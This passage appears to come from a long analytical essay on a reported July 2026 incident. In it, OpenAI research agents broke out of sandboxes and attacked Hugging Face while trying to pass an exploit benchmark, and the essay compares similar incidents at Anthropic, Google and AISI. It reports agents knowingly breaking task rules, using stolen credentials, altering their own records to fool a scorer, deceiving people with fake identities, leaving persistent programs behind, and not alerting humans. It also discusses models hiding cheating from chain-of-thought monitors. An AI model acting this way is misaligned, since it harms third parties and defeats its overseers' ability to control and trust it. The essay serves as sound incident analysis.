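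OpenAI says it left the wiki out of its August report because the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. This is only partly convincing, because the same report has a section on attacks against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says those attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach either, but it included them "to provide a more complete account", and including the wiki would also have made the account more complete.

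In a footnote published on 26 August, Wijk and colleagues wrote that several OpenAI researchers had told them the models had tended to set up various kinds of improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI could have removed the footnote but did not, so it did not hide the wider pattern entirely.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes this, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records. In a statement on X, the company described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. It promised a reporting framework of its own.

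No American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode, according to Nolan, but European law may have. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days to report the worst ones. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when. If the episode counts as serious and OpenAI knew about it on 22 June, the 15-day deadline was 7 July. Benton (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that members of the European Parliament want the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves.

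After the July attack, US Congress members Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. California's attorney general later made a similar complaint about OpenAI's answers to subpoenas.

### How independent the outside investigation was

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were helping with a "third-party assessment" of the models' behaviour. Critics object that OpenAI set the terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that those terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the assessment to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

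Wildeford is right that time was short. The investigators had six days and had to leave most of the reading to AI. But OpenAI says it has stored the internal research model in encrypted form, so it could still let outsiders study the model.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks groups like METR have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate, because they need those companies' permission to do this work. More time would not solve that problem.

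Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that worry about discouraging other companies affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI extended its original offer of two days when Wijk and colleagues found gaps in the data, and they describe its staff as very forthcoming.

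OpenAI did not fully meet METR's standard for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents and to be able to analyse the models' training data. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover training.

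## Telling loss of control from pursuit of a human-set goal

OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. Whether it had lost control of them before then depends on how "loss of control" is defined. California's attorney general alleges more than 80 losses of control at the company. OpenAI wrote in August that its models were becoming capable enough to allow "real loss of control", which suggests that it did not think what happened in July qualified.

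### What counts as losing control

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. By this demanding definition, no loss of control occurred in July, because people had a way to regain control. Hugging Face cut off the remaining attackers on 13 July, and OpenAI began ending the runs on 19 July.

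The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar for loss of control. It covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The July incident is a borderline case. OpenAI could shut the model down, but it had not reliably directed it, since hundreds of agents did things their instructions excluded. Arguably, OpenAI couldn't reliably shut it down either, because staff took eight days to learn that they should.

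Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that people's ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and that they can't control what they can't see. Sophos, a security company, thinks the key difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is that Anthropic found its incidents through its own audit. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the audit came about three months after the earliest break-in.

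In February, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applied "indications and warning", an intelligence term for watching for signs of an attack before it comes, to loss of control. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from Verma's Institute for Security and Technology, then put three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of the institute's scale. In each, a model with some autonomy broke through its intended limits and acted against real systems without anyone's specific authorisation. Grading incidents this way means that July doesn't have to be called either a catastrophe or nothing. A bare total like California's is hard to interpret without such grades, because 80 minor events could matter less than one serious one.

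Sourbut sorts incidents by what the AI does:

- *Breaking in*: it gets into a computer system without permission, as human criminals do.
- *Breaking out*: it gets past the limits of the place where its developer runs it.
- *Full escape*: it runs where its developer can't switch it off.
- *Insider infiltration*: it works covertly from within an organisation, as in Cotra's forecast of a rogue deployment.

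Agents have already broken into systems and out of sandboxes. The July attack combined a breakout from OpenAI's sandboxes with a break-in at Hugging Face, while Anthropic's six runs broke in without having to break out of anything. Sourbut calls full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical but perhaps near. Break-ins already cost trillions of dollars a year, but Sourbut considers them largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing weaknesses. A full escape is more worrying because nobody has had to practise recovering from one.

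Sourbut deliberately leaves out why AI systems do these things. "Loss of control" can describe what people are able to do or what the system is trying to do, and either kind can occur without the other. The Morris worm of 1988 had no aims of its own, yet its author could not stop it. An agent might also work against its developer on a machine that anyone in the room could unplug. The Safety Report and the EU code define loss of control by what people can do, while sceptics of the word "rogue" mostly dispute what the agents were trying to do, so both sides can be right.

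### Misra, OpenAI and Cotra on the same events

Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents communicated "because they were rewarded for communicating with each other", and that no security engineer would have let OpenAI's system run. Much of the evidence supports Misra, including the training in collaboration, the impossible tasks and the shared package store. Attacks also dropped sharply under production instructions, which suggests that the setup mattered a great deal.

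Specialists also already knew that sandboxes were weak. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a Harvard security researcher recalls that their group published a paper in 2025 on making sandbox escapes harder. Some people dismissed the danger as science fiction at the time. If experts had warned of the problem, it is easier to call the attack negligence, as Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade does.

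Newport adds in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that many powerful AI systems don't raise this fear. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and nobody worries that it will start investigating something else. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain what happened in July. The trouble comes from a particular design, a language model in a loop with tools. Newport is right about that, but it is limited comfort because AI companies are now building and selling this design.

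Misra's phrase "what they were trained to do" is ambiguous, since it can mean what the training rewarded or what the trainers wanted. The AI player in the boat-racing game did what its score rewarded, not what its designers wanted. Researchers call that gap misalignment. Misra's description is therefore compatible with OpenAI's, though people usually quote the two as opposites.

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" in which agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed." The best evidence for this is the task's instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness and said that it would fail if it used any other approach. No person asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and attacking it broke an explicit rule. One agent noted that they had drifted from the task: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

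OpenAI has an interest in this description, because misalignment is an unsolved problem for the whole industry, while negligence is one company's fault and can end up in court. But OpenAI doesn't choose between the two in its account. It also admits that the tests ran without safeguards it uses in its products, and says the incident "should never have occurred."

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, is more alarmed than either. Before seeing the data, Cotra assumed that a few agents broke out separately and stole the answers to their tests. Stealing the answers was a commonly cited motive in July, including in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which criticised people for dismissing the attack. Cotra instead found hundreds of agents working on shared projects to deceive a scorer, some at the expense of their own tasks.

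Six months before the July events, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved a single agent altering a test or opening an answer file. Cotra wrote that, compared with those cases, July feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. Another jump of the same size in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might be enough to make them try hard to keep a hidden group running. Cotra calls July a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one, because later groups could hide better and companies could make the problem less visible without fixing it.

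"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for this, and two points are weak evidence of a trend. July might also look like a smaller step if outsiders had read as much about the spring's training runs. The earlier cases come mostly from short descriptions that companies chose to publish, while Cotra had access to about 1,300 transcripts of one attack. Still, Cotra's argument requires only that the qualities that made the attack possible keep growing, even if the July agents had no grand aims.

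Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They write that the safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to give models the goals people intend. The practical disagreement is over how much fixing the sandboxes would help, and Misra thinks it would leave little of the problem. OpenAI and Cotra think the model would still look for a way to cheat whenever it got stuck, and would sooner or later run somewhere with a weaker sandbox.

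### Whether "rogue" treats software as a person

An August 2026 article in Fortune quotes a critic who says people use such language because the systems are so complicated, and that describing them that way "carries a lot of risk".

The critic says that the agents in Anthropic's incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Tris Simondsen, a reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), makes a similar complaint, writing that the models are "ruthlessly optimizing the math we gave them inside an underspecified environment."

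Both remarks reflect a worry that describing software as rebellious excuses the company that ran it. The critic is also partly right about Anthropic, which told its agents to find a flag and set no limits on where they could look. But in four runs the agents carried on after recognising that a target was real, which Anthropic had not told them to do.

Words like "goal" and "know" can describe behaviour without implying an inner life, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. People say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this helps them predict its next move, and they don't have to believe the program has feelings. Such descriptions can also be tested. Højmark and colleagues found that changing a model's beliefs about its grader changed how often it broke a promise. We could predict that result by assuming the model is trying to please the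 grader, but not by saying that it is only mathematics, since that is true whatever the model believes.

Calling an agent "rogue" claims more than saying it has a goal, because "rogue" suggests rebellion, and the July transcripts show little sign of that. One can avoid the word and still be concerned. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, discusses an article whose headline denied that OpenAI's models had gone rogue, and he considers the attack the clearest warning shot so far. Describing software as goal-directed also doesn't excuse its owner, just as the law holds a dog's owner responsible when it bites someone, even though the dog has its own aims.

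### Five tests

An invented case shows what would help to settle the matter. A company asks an agent to clear a backlog of customer complaints and forbids it to email customers. The agent emails them anyway, because that is faster. Five questions then help to show how serious this is:

1. *Did a person ask for the act?* The company asked for the goal but ruled out the method.
2. *Did the agent know it was out of bounds?* It did if it wrote "emails are forbidden" before sending them, but perhaps not if the rule had dropped out of the text it could see.
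3. *Did it hide the act from people?* It might have deleted the emails from the sent folder.
4. *Did the aim outlast the task?* It might have kept emailing customers after the backlog was gone.
5. *Would it have stopped when told?* A manager might order it to stop and find it sending emails from another account.

An agent that knowingly breaks a rule but hides nothing and stops when told is misaligned but still under control. If it also hides what it does, people may not know to stop it. If it keeps going after an order to stop, they have started to lose control in the EU code's sense. An agent that breaks no rule can still do great harm, as Anthropic's tests showed, but the fault then lies mainly with whoever set the task.

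### What the attackers wanted

On the first test, the July attack looks much like the invented case. People set the goal of passing ExploitGym and ruled out the method the agents used. The agents' reasons for joining the attack show how closely they kept to that goal. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label every reason it found in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July.

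| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents had between three and four reasons each on average. The AI model judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Both reasons stem from the goal of passing the test. None of the categories concerns escaping from OpenAI, staying in operation or harming Hugging Face. This is the best evidence for the sceptics' claim that the agents were pursuing a goal people had set.

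The 66 agents that sought shared credentials or infrastructure fit that claim less well. Such access is useful for almost any goal, and many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, which first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, was looking for records of other agents' attempts and reasoned that it could "help broader ecosystem." OpenAI says some agents stopped considering what would help their own task and looked for anything that might help the group. An agent that collects access in case it proves useful is harder to predict than one looking for a particular file.

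The figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the 100 agents are only about a seventh of the attackers. Agents that joined in the busiest hour arrived when the board was full of talk about Hugging Face, so those that joined earlier may have had different reasons.

### What they knew, and the few that held back

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test, and found none.

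That sample is small. If a quarter of all the agents had believed the attack was allowed, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). With 30 transcripts, the chance of missing them all would be about the same if 9% had believed it (0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.059). We can safely say that awareness was common, but not that it was universal.

Awareness rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on the board at the time, more than 90% joined the attack. Some of the others, at most about 53, may have been busy with something else. A few clearly refused, including the two that called the attack unethical or "clearly infrastructure hacking" and one that decided to keep away after working out that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop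 the transfer of private data.

Other agents took part in the attack but objected to particular steps. One had a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It held back because of the "huge ethical risks", in the investigators' paraphrase, but went on using stolen credentials. The veto on emailing a dataset's owner is stranger. It apparently came from 38148c, which had already helped with the break-in by finding the leaked tokens and the first serious flaw, yet objected that a polite email would manipulate a real person.

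These cases suggest that the agents could often recognise limits on what they were allowed to do, and sometimes kept to them. But they were inconsistent about which limits they kept, and usually gave them up for a possible higher score or to follow their peers.

No agent alerted a person, and only three to six considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it, and none looked for one. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One saw a private key exposed in a log and posted a call for urgent containment. OpenAI could have made a report more likely by giving its agents somewhere to send one, so their failure to report is only partly evidence about their aims.

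### Whom they were trying to deceive

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contain altered results. Whenever an agent explained itself in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, its stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

When agents tried to get past automated security checks, it was usually because a check blocked their next step. Few of their deceptions were aimed at people. In one of the clearer cases, an agent picked whichever stolen account looked more established, so that a dataset's owner would be more likely to approve its request.

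Cheating a scorer is much less sinister than plotting against people, as the sceptics can fairly point out, but an altered record misleads whoever reads it, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive people. The investigators were reading the same transcripts the agents had tampered with, and they can't rule out subtler changes that they missed.

Agents tested by the UK institute, AISI, went further and tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Fortune reports that they made fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Scientific American quotes AISI as referring to "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". This is the strongest evidence from the summer of agents deceiving real people. Its main weakness is that AISI doesn't know whether the agents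 thought those people were real or part of the exercise.

### Whether they would have stopped

The July agents' aims spread beyond their own tasks. Some risked failing so that others could learn from it, and some left programs behind to send information to the board after their own runs ended. But they were still helping other agents pass the same test. When PHASEONE-big's helpers found no link between Hugging Face and the programs in ExploitGym, it seems to have lost interest in the attack. An agent that valued access to Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest when no link was found.

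Most of what remained after the agents stopped running was material they had left behind. Their keys and code in the package store let a later group regain administrator access. Access can therefore last longer than the goal it served, so a clean-up is necessary even if no agent wanted to persist.

Nobody knows whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop, because no account describes a person giving them one. OpenAI ended the runs from outside, which doesn't require an agent's cooperation. The UK institute's runs also ended without such an order. Schneier quotes an explanation that, in the runs with unsanctioned behaviour, alert people, platforms' defences and a limited supply of tokens (the units of text a model processes) kept Mythos 5 from ever capturing its flag.

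There are hints both for and against loss of control. Agents often paused when a peer posted HOLD, and two models in other companies' tests stopped by themselves when they realised that their targets were real. The agents on the German wiki worked around a person who was plainly trying to stop their posts, but that person was a stranger, not their developer. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

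### How far to trust the written reasoning

Most of these answers depend on the agent's chain of thought, which is stronger evidence for some than for others. If an agent writes that an attack is outside its task and then joins the attack, the statement is strong evidence that it had registered the limit, because it counts against the agent. Finding nothing in the chain of thought about hiding from people is weaker evidence that the agent wasn't trying to hide, because a model can act on something it never writes down.

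In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Both models are old now, but the result is a good reason not to assume a model had no bad motive just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

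Training can teach a model to leave its plans out of its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. With enough of this pressure, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues think this may be why the July agents wrote so openly in theirs. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." The investigators looked for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none.

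The July reasoning is therefore probably more candid than most, though readers outside OpenAI see only what an AI model selected, much of it paraphrased. There is strong evidence that many agents knew they were out of bounds, and fairly good evidence that they wanted to beat the scorer. It is less certain that they had no wish to deceive people, but their behaviour suggests they had none. Agents trying to avoid human attention would be unlikely to act so conspicuously that they brought down the package store.

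### The main incidents compared

The table applies the five tests to the main incidents. It includes the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 as an example of agents doing what their users wanted. "None reported" means only that no published account describes any.

| Incident | Did a person ask for it? | Did the agents know it was out of bounds? | Did they hide it from people? | Did the aim outlast the task? | Would they have stopped when told? |
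|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Yes, the spies did | The spies lied to them about the purpose | Not from their users | None reported | Unknown; their users did not want them to stop |
| German wiki, May–July 2026 | They were to look up answers, not to post | Probably; they shared ways around restrictions | They discussed impersonating moderators | None reported | Unknown; they worked around a moderator's deletions |
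| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Only the goal; the rules excluded the method | Often | Rarely; they mainly tried to fool a scorer | It spread to other agents' tasks in the same test | Unknown; OpenAI ended the runs |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Only the goal; no rule limited the targets | They recognised that the target was real | None reported | None reported | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Only the goal; no rule limited the targets | It had doubts, then decided that nothing was real | It disguised a harmful package | None reported | Unknown |
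| Google, May 2026 | Only the goal | Not at first | None reported | None reported | Probably; it stopped unprompted at real companies |
| AISI, July 2026 | Only the goal | Unclear; they may have thought it was all a test | Yes, with fake identities, if they knew the people were real | One left accounts and instructions for later agents | Unknown |
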